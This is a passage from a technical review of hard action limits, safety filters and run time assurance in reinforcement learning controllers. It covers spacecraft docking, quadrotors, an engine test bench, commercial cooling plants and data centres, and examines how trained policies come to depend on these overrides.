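| Filter | Safe cases in mixed groups | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% |
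| Uses the planner's own summary | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| Uses a summary trained for planning and safety together | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Uses a separate summary trained only for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

The first two summaries lost most of the information about where the block was, so their filters often stopped the ball when the way was clear. With the better summary's filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. The working filters could make finer distinctions than the groups, so the proof doesn't directly predict their refusal rates. The experiment covers only one maze and uses a planner instead of a learned policy, but it shows how much performance can depend on what information the filter has.

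Designers who learn their bounds from data have to explicitly discourage unnecessarily tight ones, because a network rewarded only for safety can set the tightest limits possible without reducing its reward. Eisele and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for tight limits when they train the network that sets them.

A rule can also be far from perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense without reducing performance, as long as the best policy would never take the actions it forbids. Forbidding full heating in a room that is already too warm usually meets this weaker condition, even if the heating would damage nothing.

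### Finding the source of a loss

If an agent with an override performs worse than an ordinary one, the designer can first train both for longer, with several random seeds. If the gap closes, training was the cause. If it remains, the designer can loosen the bounds wherever this is still safe and retrain. A lasting improvement suggests that the override rule caused the gap. This test can mislead if training is short. In the bedroom, for example, looser rules gave worse results after 500 days.

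If the override repeatedly blocks a harmless action, as the cap does before 20:00, the rule needs more information or a better formula. If every faster or cheaper alternative would break the requirement, as with the pendulum's shorter route, the loss comes from the task, and recovering it requires changing the requirement or the equipment. For example, stronger brakes would let a car follow more closely.

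## Should the override be active during training, in use, or both?

An override can be on or off while an agent trains, and on or off once the agent goes to work. That gives four arrangements:

| | Off in use | On in use |
|---|---|---|
| Off in training | No protection at any time | The policy meets the override for the first time in use |
| On in training | The policy loses an override it has always had | The policy keeps the override it trained with |

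The heating rule still limited the trained agents of Di Natale and colleagues at times, so switching it off would have changed some of their commands. Dependence is the amount by which a policy's performance or safety suffers when someone switches the override off. If $J(x, y)$ is the average result of agents with the override in setting $x$ during training and setting $y$ in use, then

$$\text{dependence} = J(\text{on},\text{on}) - J(\text{on},\text{off}).$$

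The harm done by training with the override is $J(\text{off},\text{off}) - J(\text{on},\text{off})$, which compares agents trained without and with the override when it is off during use. A large dependence doesn't prove such harm, because an agent trained without the override may also do better when it is on.

### 880 agents, with and without the override

The largest comparison is *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). Run time assurance is the aerospace term for this kind of override. Hamilton's team had tried to replicate earlier safe-learning studies from the original code, and almost all the reported improvements disappeared once the comparison was fair. Some studies had given only the protected agents easier starting positions, or had tuned only those agents' settings.

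Their agents balanced a pendulum or docked a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The override enforces a speed limit that falls with distance, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Because the limit at 20 m is still above 0.2 m/s, the override prevents a dangerously fast approach but doesn't by itself ensure a slow enough arrival.

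Hamilton and colleagues used four kinds of override. An explicit override checks whether the state is in a safe set that engineers worked out beforehand, while an implicit one simulates a backup controller to check whether the system could still recover. Either kind can replace the whole command with the backup controller's, as Simplex does, or change the command only as much as necessary, as a barrier-function filter does.

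There were also five ways of training:

- no override
- no override, with a penalty for breaking the safety limit
- an override
- an override, with a penalty each time it intervened
- an override, with the applied action stored instead of the proposed one

The experiments covered every combination on the docking tasks, with both PPO and SAC. On the pendulum, they covered one kind of override and four ways of training. This gave 88 groups of ten agents, each trained with its own random seed. Each trained agent then completed 100 test runs with the override on and 100 with it off.

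The table shows the percentage of runs in which PPO agents docked successfully in two dimensions. The first number is with the override on and the second with it off.

| Training | Explicit Simplex | Implicit Simplex | Explicit filter | Implicit filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 60 / 47 | 73 / 27 | 61 / 37 | 49 / 20 |
| No override, speeding penalty | 67 / 68 | 91 / 93 | 68 / 69 | 78 / 76 |
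| Override | 85 / 83 | 92 / 34 | 96 / 23 | 96 / 19 |
| Override, intervention penalty | 88 / 89 | 73 / 46 | 93 / 80 | 95 / 77 |

For three of the four overrides, agents that trained with the override and without a penalty failed most of their dockings once it was turned off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents trained with an override always risk becoming dependent on it, and that which agents do depends on the random seed.

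The first row complicates this conclusion. When the implicit Simplex override was removed, the protected agents fell from 92% to 34%, but agents that had never trained with it also fell, from 73% to 27%, so the protected agents did slightly better alone than the ordinary ones. Protected agents did clearly worse alone only if they had trained with the explicit filter, at 23% against 37%. Mostly, the protected agents hadn't lost a skill that ordinary training would have given them. Neither group had learned the speed limit, because the reward increased for getting closer and included no penalty for speeding. With the override off, both groups broke the limit on roughly 115 to 155 steps per run, while agents that trained alone with a speeding penalty broke it about once.

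Agents can also depend on the override even when their success rate barely changes without it. Agents trained with the explicit Simplex override and no intervention penalty docked almost as often without the override, but they were speeding on 155 steps per run. Adding the penalty during training reduced this to about one step.

The intervention penalty worked less well with the other three overrides, where agents still broke the speed limit on about 150 steps per run. One likely reason is that the penalty was too small. An agent lost 0.001 points per intervention, or about 0.1 to 0.2 points over the 100 to 200 interventions in a typical run. It earned one point for docking and lost at least 0.1 points for each step of speeding. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

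### Which way of training was best?

Hamilton and colleagues judged agents mainly by how well they performed with the override off. By that standard, training without an override and penalising violations worked best, and training with an override and penalising interventions came second. They recommend the second approach when training itself has to be safe.

If the override will stay on in use, the other number in each cell matters more, and the ranking changes. With three of the four overrides, agents trained with the override and an intervention penalty docked more often than agents trained without an override but with a speeding penalty. The docking rates were 93% against 68% with one filter and 95% against 78% with the other.

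They preferred explicit Simplex, arguing that it intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent collects more varied data than it does behind a filter that keeps making small corrections. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than one might expect from the number of agents. The four groups in the table's second row all trained without an override and apparently in the same way, yet their success alone ranged from 68% to 93%, so two groups of ten can differ by 25 percentage points by chance. In three dimensions, implicit Simplex did about as well as explicit Simplex when there was an intervention penalty.

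PPO gained more from the override than SAC did. Hamilton and colleagues argue that PPO learns from its own recent behaviour, so steering that behaviour toward success helps it directly. SAC gives extra value to actions it has rarely tried, and the override stops it from learning what some of them do. The comparison favours PPO, though, because the docking reward had been designed for it. No group of SAC agents docked in more than 11% of its runs.

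They also report that dependence was less common with SAC. Their docking results don't clearly support this, because the SAC agents hardly ever docked, so their success rate had little room to fall when the override was turned off. In two dimensions, all nine groups of SAC agents trained with an override other than explicit Simplex had returns near zero with the override on and between −36 and −49 with it off.

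Storing the applied action suits PPO badly, and it severely hurt PPO's performance on every task. PPO agents trained this way succeeded in at most 3% of docking runs. They kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the override on, but for only 65 on average with it off. SAC agents trained on the same kind of data balanced the pendulum with or without the override.

PPO's advantage may also be specific to these tasks. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and two algorithms that use a replay buffer on a pendulum with an override, and PPO did far worse than the other two. They suggest that a replay buffer makes it easier to learn from rare, large penalties, here 100 points for an intervention and 1,000 for a failure.

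### How large should the correction penalty be?

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty that Hamilton and colleagues had held fixed. Their PPO agents flew a simulated quadrotor in a five-second figure eight with a predictive safety filter. The allowed space was 5% smaller than the figure, so no safe flight could follow it exactly. The highest possible return was 250.

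The protected agents trained with three changes at once. The filter corrected their actions, the reward included a penalty for the squared correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The other agents trained without any of these changes, though some received a penalty for violating a constraint. Each version had five seeds and 100 test starts.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation | Rate of change of the command (m/s) | Time per training step |
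|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% | 16.4 | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67.0% | 4.7 | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% | 9.4 | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% | 7.5 | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% | 3.8 | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% | 3.0 | 12.6 ms |

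Agents trained with a weight of 1 were almost useless without the filter. Those trained with a weight of 10 had the same average return with or without it. With the filter on, they scored only three points lower than the weight-1 agents, much less than the spread of about 14, and their commands changed half as fast, which means less chattering. On these figures, a weight of 10 is the better choice even for a designer who doesn't plan to remove the filter.

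Agents from every version violated constraints when the filter was off, even those whose average return didn't change. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations. With a weight of 10, the spread in return between test flights was 14 with the filter on and 50 with it off, so some flights without it probably went badly wrong. With the filter on, no test had violations. The few violations during training came from soft constraints, which let the filter exceed a limit slightly when it could find no other solution.

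Training with the filter improved final performance only slightly, by 7% over agents with no penalty and by 2% over those with the best violation penalty. The 2% difference is well within the spread. Of the three changes, filtering the actions removed most of the violations, penalising corrections smoothed the commands, and starting from safe states accounted for much of the faster learning.

Agents with all three changes reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary agents needed, and a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching a return of 200 in simulation took about twice the computing time. On a real drone, where each step uses flight time, needing fewer steps would be a much bigger advantage.

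Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained agents in a simulator and flew each version five times on a small real quadrotor with the filter on. Out of a maximum return of 375, agents from ordinary training scored 264, those trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 312, and those trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 scored 316. The filter-trained agents' commands changed about 40% faster than the penalty-trained agents' commands. Training with a well-chosen penalty and no filter gave nearly the same return in flight, but those agents violated constraints on 14.3% of their training steps, compared with 6.3% for the filter-trained agents. The filter also slowed training much less here, increasing the time per step from 14.4 to 16.4 ms, because the more detailed simulator already took most of the time.

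### Adding an override after training

Every version of the drone agent trained without the filter lost return when the filter was switched on. The loss was 22 points without a penalty and between 8 and 21 points with one. Some of the loss was unavoidable because the best flight path broke the constraints, but training with the filter recovered up to 14 points.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured a much larger loss from adding a filter only after training. The filter was a neural network trained to correct unsafe actions. On the Circle driving task, policies trained with the filter had an average return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for policies that had it added afterwards. The share of safe runs was 100% with filtered training and 98.4% without. The policies trained without the filter also varied far more between seeds.

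Part of that loss may come from a worse filter. Zhang and colleagues note that a policy that never adapts keeps proposing unsafe actions, which fill the replay buffer and make it harder for the filter to learn. In a second test, which partly separates the two effects, they trained new policies with a fixed, already trained filter. The return was 18.5 and every run was safe, so policies can adapt to a filter without learning alongside it.

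The simplest explanation for the loss is that the policy chooses actions as if they will be carried out, but the override changes some of them. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which a policy that didn't account for its filter kept attempting unsafe actions. Wu and colleagues say it is critical to apply the same filter in training and in use, because the policy then learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

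Adding an override only after training can also reveal that the override is faulty. In three-dimensional docking, Hamilton and colleagues' implicit filter intervened on every step. PPO agents trained without an override, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 80% of runs when the filter was off and 3% when it was on. Three groups of PPO agents that trained with the filter had exactly the same average return in testing. Their policies evidently had no influence on the spacecraft, so training couldn't help them. The other three overrides barely affected agents that had learned the speed limit on their own, which suggests that adding an override late does little harm if the policy already behaves as the override requires.

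### Removing the override after training

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter only in training, because humanoid robots have little computing time to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state, whereas a simulator can supply exact values. The method filters the actions in simulation and adds a reward term that favours actions satisfying the barrier condition. A real humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. However, the filter's guarantee doesn't carry over, because nothing blocks an unsafe action if the trained network outputs one.

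A drop in interventions during training is encouraging, but not enough to justify removing the override. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily in early episodes and much less in later ones. The filter was active in every episode shown, so the remaining corrections may still have been necessary.

Haroon and colleagues give a clearer warning that testing an agent only under its training conditions can understate how often it needs the override. Their agents choose both a command and how long to wait before the next decision, and they earn more reward for waiting longer. If the predicted tilt is too large, an override substitutes a conventional controller and the shortest wait. On a cart that balances a pole, the best trained agents needed the override on only 0.04% of decisions at the training mass.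 When the real mass was 30% lower than in training, one of these agents needed it on 13.9% of decisions, though every run still finished safely.

The same study also reports what happened without an override, but it removed the override and the 100-point penalty together, and compared separately trained agents. It therefore compares having both safeguards with having neither, and doesn't measure dependence. On three simple systems, agents without them waited less between decisions:

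| System | With override and penalty | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

They also strayed further, with position errors about twice as large on the cart and three times as large on the quadrotor. The exception was a quadrotor in three dimensions, where the wait was about 0.3 seconds either way, although tilting roughly doubled without the safeguards. That result comes from a single seed. The backup controller also failed its stability check on this system, so an intervention might not have saved the quadrotor.

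### What carries over to plain saturation

Of Hamilton and colleagues' four overrides, the two filters are closest to hard action saturation because they change the proposed action as little as possible. Among agents trained without a penalty, those trained with these filters performed best with the override active and worst without it. Clipping can also make an agent dependent on the override through action aliasing, in which different proposed actions result in the same executed action.

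The training method could greatly affect how the controller behaves if someone switches the override off. In the bedroom example with a cap of 75% power, the network trained with the actor penalty would then heat at 77.5%, while a network trained without a penalty whose output had stayed at 0.9 would heat at 95%. These figures apply only to states that occurred in training. If training never included a hot room with the heating on, the network could output anything there.

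De Cooman and colleagues' rescaling creates a stronger dependence on the bounds. With bounds of −1 and −0.5, an output of 0.4 gives 17.5% power. If the program loses the bounds and uses the full range, the same output gives 70%. A correction penalty can't help, because rescaled actions always fall within the bounds and so are never corrected.

There is less reason to remove saturation than to remove Yang and colleagues' filter, because clipping takes almost no computing time and the filter's fivefold slowdown on the drone doesn't apply. With the filter, there were almost no violations while the drone was training. Because that filter planned ahead, saturation can match the result only if its bounds keep the system in a control-invariant set.

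Learning to respect the bounds may be easier with saturation than with a predictive filter, because the heating rule depends only on quantities in the network's input, while the filter's correction comes from an optimisation that the network has to imitate. A correction penalty is therefore a promising way to reduce dependence on clipping, but the best weight for a heater can't be reliably inferred from the best weight for a quadrotor.

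### If the override fails

An agent's dependence on the override has little effect on average results when the override fails rarely and at random. Agents trained with the explicit filter and no penalty failed to dock in 4.3% of runs with the filter on and 77% with it off. If the filter is off in one run out of a thousand, their overall failure rate rises only to 4.4%.

Real failures may last longer or come at worse moments. If a software update disables the override and nobody notices, the 77% failure rate applies to every later run. Unusual conditions can also disable the override at the same time as they cause the policy to make errors. A designer who knows that a policy depends on the override can have the system stop, or switch to an ordinary thermostat, as soon as the override stops responding.

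An independent policy doesn't help if the override fails while still in control. A cap stuck at zero leaves the bedroom cold whatever the network outputs, just as the faulty docking filter acted regardless of the policy. An independent policy may not help with a bad sensor either. If the network and the heating rule share a thermometer that reads too low, both will overheat the room. Giving the rule its own thermometer would protect against that fault, however the agent was trained.

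## What has been shown on real equipment?

Di Natale et al. and De Cooman et al. tested their rules only in simulation. Costanzo et al. used a real room, but their controller could only turn power on or off, so there was no range of power to clip. The best-documented trials on larger equipment are few, and they combine action limits with other safeguards, so their results don't show the effect of the limits alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a 2026 review, concludes that evidence from deployed cooling controllers has not kept up with the algorithms.

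### An engine that learned on the test bench

The physical experiment closest to hard action saturation used a single-cylinder research engine at RWTH Aachen University. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (2025), Bedei, Koch and colleagues let an untrained network control the engine. It compresses its fuel until the fuel ignites without a spark, which is efficient and clean but hard to control because hot gas from one combustion affects the next. A single bad command can make the pressure rise fast enough to damage the engine, or make it misfire and shut down.

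Before every combustion, the policy chose how long to inject gasoline, how long to inject ethanol, and how much exhaust gas to trap in the cylinder. The pressure was supposed to rise by no more than 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation. No formula gives the commands that respect this limit, so Bedei and colleagues measured them first. A program started from a safe setting and moved away from it in small steps along fixed directions. It turned back when the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired, and each time refined its estimate of how far the commands could safely go. It kept separate estimates for different conditions in the previous combustion. The measurements took 68,000 combustion cycles, or about an hour and a half at 1,500 revolutions per minute.

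During learning, a monitor compared each proposed action with these measurements. It scaled the actions so that the safe setting was at 0 and the ends of the hardware's range were at a distance of 1, and allowed a distance of

$$R_{\text{safe}} = 0.15 + \sum_l w_l R_l,$$

where $R_l$ is the measured limit in a nearby direction and the weights $w_l$ favour directions that are closer and better measured. The 0.15 is a tolerance that lets the agent make small violations and learn from them. If the measured limit is 0.5, for example, the agent may go as far as 0.65. The monitor pulls a proposal at 0.9 straight back toward the safe setting until it is at 0.65.

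With one command, this is hard action saturation. With three, the monitor scales down all three changes by the same factor, so the applied action is usually not the nearest allowed one. The agent also received a penalty for corrections. The constants used with the penalty formula show that two of its terms were swapped in print; as written, it would penalize safe actions instead of unsafe ones.

Bedei and colleagues report how often the monitor intervened for one load and one range of combustion timing:

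| Training so far | Proposed actions outside the limits |
|---|---|
| 2,000 cycles | 88.5% |
| 12,500 cycles | 53.2% |
| 27,000 cycles | 12.9% |

They attribute the fall to the penalty. Some of it probably came from the exploration noise, which also shrank by 5% at a time during training and so produced fewer proposals far from the policy's own choice. At 27,000 cycles, the monitor was still correcting about one action in eight.

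Training converged after about 50,000 cycles, or 1.1 hours of running, and took about two hours including pauses. The pressure occasionally exceeded its limit throughout training, mostly by small amounts. Bedei and colleagues attribute this to the tolerance and the randomness of combustion.

In a test after training, the agent held the engine's load with a typical error of 0.137 bar, slightly worse than the 0.107 bar of an existing neural-network controller. The agent broke the pressure-rise limit in 19 cycles, against 330 for the other controller, which could not take the limit into account. This comparison doesn't show how much the monitor contributed, since the agent's reward also penalised fast pressure rises.

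In a second experiment, Bedei and colleagues retrained the finished policy to run the engine with half its energy from ethanol. This took the engine into conditions they had not measured, so they had to switch the monitor off and reduce the exploration noise instead. At the start of this experiment, the same policy broke the pressure limit 159 times in its test. The two tests may have followed different load profiles, so the difference from the earlier 19 doesn't measure the monitor's effect, but it is a reason not to credit the lower count to the policy alone. After another 120,000 cycles of learning without the monitor, violations had fallen to 4, while the load error had grown from 0.139 to 0.237 bar.

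Other engine studies have shown less. Norouzi, Shahpouri and colleagues also corrected a network's commands in *Safe deep reinforcement learning in diesel engine emission control*, but only in simulation, as Bedei and colleagues point out. An earlier reinforcement learning controller with a safety shield controlled the boost pressure of a real diesel engine, but it could only choose from a fixed list of actions.

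### Tuning the heat pump of an electric car

In *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2026), a learning algorithm tuned the air conditioning of a real electric car in a climate chamber. It searched for the most efficient subcooling at each combination of outdoor temperature and humidity. Subcooling is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. More subcooling improves cooling but raises the pressure after the compressor, which can exceed the system's operating limits.

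The learner could set the subcooling between 3 and 30 degrees. It started at 15 degrees and tried settings on either side. A control barrier function and a statistical model updated after each trial then determined how far the next trial could go without exceeding the pressure limit. That limit was 1,900 or 2,100 kPa, depending on the test. Two conventional controllers applied the chosen setting.

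Efficiency was within 2% of the true optimum in every condition checked, and calibration took 69% less time than the usual method of filling in a table by experiment. Both choosing informative trials and avoiding unsafe ones saved time. The pressure limit mattered mainly during exploration. In one test the best setting was about 14 degrees, while the pressure would have reached 2,100 kPa only at about 25 degrees. The final controller could therefore perform well without going near the limit, unlike a heating controller that does best at the edge of the comfort range.

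### Two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by Google and DeepMind at two plants that cool buildings by pumping chilled water through them. One plant serves a university campus, and the other serves a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent sent the plant up to 12 commands, such as the target temperature of each chiller's water and the flow through the pumps. The usual controller, a set of rules written by engineers, remained as the fallback.

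Several safeguards stood between the agent and the equipment:

| Safeguard | What it did |
|---|---|
| 59 limits on commands | The agent never considered a command outside them |
| 24 limits on measurements, such as water temperature | The agent discarded commands that it predicted would break them |
| Checks in the building's management system | They could change a command before it reached the equipment |
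| Automatic handback | The usual controller took over after too large a violation, or if the agent found no allowed command |
| Manual switch | An operator had to enable the agent, and either the researchers or the plant's supplier, Trane, could disable it |

Only the limits on commands resemble hard action saturation, but the program applied them through a search instead of clipping a network's output. It generated about 100,000 combinations of commands that satisfied all 59 limits, used ten neural networks to predict the energy use and measurements that would follow from each, and picked from those that remained. Luo and colleagues chose this search because the limits interacted, which made it hard to build a network whose output would satisfy them all. For example, one temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some set by the building's manager.

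For the 24 limits on measurements, the program added a margin for uncertainty in its predictions. For example, if the water must stay below 7.2 °C and the networks predict an average peak of 7.0 °C for a command, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the program discards the command because the sum, 7.3 °C, is over the limit. The program could not guarantee that these limits would hold, because it relied on predictions to enforce them. The agent stayed within them most of the time, about as often as the usual controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

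The agent learned on the equipment, and the researchers retrained its networks every day on the latest data. About 5% of its decisions were exploratory, but it explored only among commands within the limits. A handwritten rule, rather than the agent, chose the number of chillers, because a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once in two hours and the agent's predictions reached only 15 minutes ahead.

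Over three months at each site, the agent and the usual controller ran the plant on alternate days. After allowing for differences in weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of 9% and 13%. They say they could not measure how much each of their design choices contributed. The limits probably saved nothing, because their purpose was to rule out commands. In several cases, the limits stopped the agent from taking actions that it would otherwise have chosen and that the usual controller did take. The researchers and Trane then loosened the limits. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the limits ruled out the command with the lowest predicted energy use, or how often the usual controller had to take over.

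*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of broad, lasting use. It doesn't count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source showing that the controller was not a predictive one. Luo and colleagues say, though, that their algorithm is similar to the one Google used.

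### A data centre with the limit in the reward

Data centre operators are reluctant to let an agent explore at all. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trains its cooling policy in a simulator because learning online could overheat the servers. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from the existing controllers, so they needed neither a simulator nor exploration. They then ran the policy in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, where it set the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units every five minutes.

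The air in front of the servers had to stay below 25 °C. Zhan and colleagues put this limit into the reward used in training, as a penalty of

$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,T - 25}\right)$$

for each sensor, multiplied by a weight. The penalty is 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C, which discourages a violation but can't prevent one. The paper describes no rule that takes over at 25 °C and no automatic fallback. It does describe a gradual introduction. The operator first allowed the policy to control only four units in each room while the conventional controllers ran the others, then six, and finally all of them.

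The policy reduced the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21%, with no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours. This is good evidence that a well-trained policy can run safely without hard action saturation under these conditions, but weaker evidence about rare events. If violations occurred at random and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would not rule out, at 95% confidence, one about every 670 hours, or once a month. In a two-week comparison, the conventional controller also kept the air below 25 °C, so the limit may not have been very demanding.

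In a smaller but harder test, Zhan and colleagues built a room with 22 servers, lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C, and ran several methods for six hours at each of three loads. Their own policy again had no violations. Two other learning methods used less energy than some of the methods tested but let the air get too warm.

Zhan and colleagues also smoothed the commands by averaging the policy's last five outputs. If the policy suddenly switches to full cooling, only a fifth of the change takes effect at once, and the rest follows over the next 20 minutes. This averaging would delay any override placed before it, as a rate limit would.

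### When no action is allowed

Limits can contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires a heater to run at 25% power or more to keep pipes from freezing, while another caps it at 10% because the building's electrical supply is overloaded. The clipping formula $\max(l, \min(u, x))$ returns the lower bound $l$, 25%, whatever the network proposes. If the programmer had written $\min(u, \max(l, x))$, which is equivalent as long as the bounds don't cross, the heater would get 10%. Unless someone checks for crossed bounds, the order of the two functions determines which safety rule applies. Brosowsky's driving rule avoids this by giving priority to the limit that prevents a collision.

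At the cooling plants, some of the 59 limits depended on values that the building's manager had chosen, and in some five-minute steps no combination of commands satisfied all the limits. When that happened, the usual controller took over, and the researchers then worked with Trane to find and fix the conflict. Luo and colleagues note that the managers had never had to write down their limits so rigorously before.

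The engine's monitor always has an action available, because its formula always allows a distance of at least 0.15 from the safe setting. This protection relies on the assumption that the setting is still safe in the engine's present condition.

In *A transformer-based reinforcement learning framework for autonomous training of industrial robotic manipulators*, Kenjayeva and Galimov (2026) describe a program that replaces a robot arm's proposed command with the nearest one that respects limits on joint angles, speed, torque, workspace and distance from obstacles. They say that if no such command exists, a real robot must do something defined in advance, such as a controlled stop. But they don't specify how quickly the robot must stop, how far the arm must stay from obstacles, what margin covers errors in the model, or which solver finds the nearest command.

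They also don't say whether the command is a joint's speed or its torque. This affects safety because their check predicts the next position by multiplying the command by the time step, which is correct for a speed but not for a torque. Even for a speed, the check covers only one step ahead, so it doesn't show that a fast-moving arm can stop in time.

A moving obstacle can easily leave such a program with no allowed command. Suppose the arm must stay at least 5 cm from any object, and a box slides to within 3 cm of it. If the arm can move at most 0.5 m/s and the program chooses a command every 10 ms, the arm can retreat only 0.5 cm before the next check, so every command breaks the limit, including standing still. The programmer has to allow the stop explicitly or write a different rule that accepts any movement away from the box.

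Stopping is also unsafe for some machines. A robot arm that stops may trap someone's hand, and a cooling plant that stops lets the building warm up. An insulin pump can suspend delivery when blood glucose is low, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so it has to stop before glucose reaches a dangerous level.

Kenjayeva and Galimov report no collisions in their tests, but they didn't test the policy without the correction step or report how often that step changed a command. It is also unclear whether any of the tests used real equipment. They state that all experiments were simulated and that no industrial robot was used, yet they present a spot-welding demonstration on a car production line, for which they report no measurements.

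### Independent interlocks

An interlock is a separate device that stops a machine when its own sensor detects danger, such as a cut-out that turns off a boiler when the water gets too hot. It usually acts later and more drastically than hard action saturation, but it covers faults that saturation cannot:

| Fault | Saturation in the controller's program | Check on a second computer with the same sensor | Interlock with its own sensor |
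|---|---|---|---|
| The network proposes a bad command | limits it at once | limits it at once | stops the machine once the danger threshold is reached |
| The controller's computer freezes | may fail too | still works | still works |
| The controller's sensor reads wrongly | applies the wrong bounds | applies the wrong bounds | still works |

The engine used the arrangement in the middle column. The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a general-purpose computer that can't guarantee that it will finish a calculation on time, while the monitor ran on an industrial controller that can. The policy's command arrived on time in more than 99.9% of cycles, and Bedei and colleagues relied on the monitor in the remaining cycles. But the policy and monitor both used values calculated from the same cylinder measurements, so a faulty pressure sensor could cause errors in both.

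The building management system's checks at the cooling plants were likewise separate from the agent, but Luo and colleagues don't say whether the checks had their own sensors. This matters because the agent adapted to a sensor error. At one point, a chiller's thermometer read about 1.1 °C higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the water was supposed to stay below 7.2 °C. The agent learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which gave 7.2 °C in the main pipe and saved energy. If the main pipe's thermometer had instead been reading too low, the agent would have learned to deliver water that was too warm, and any check that used that thermometer would have missed the problem.
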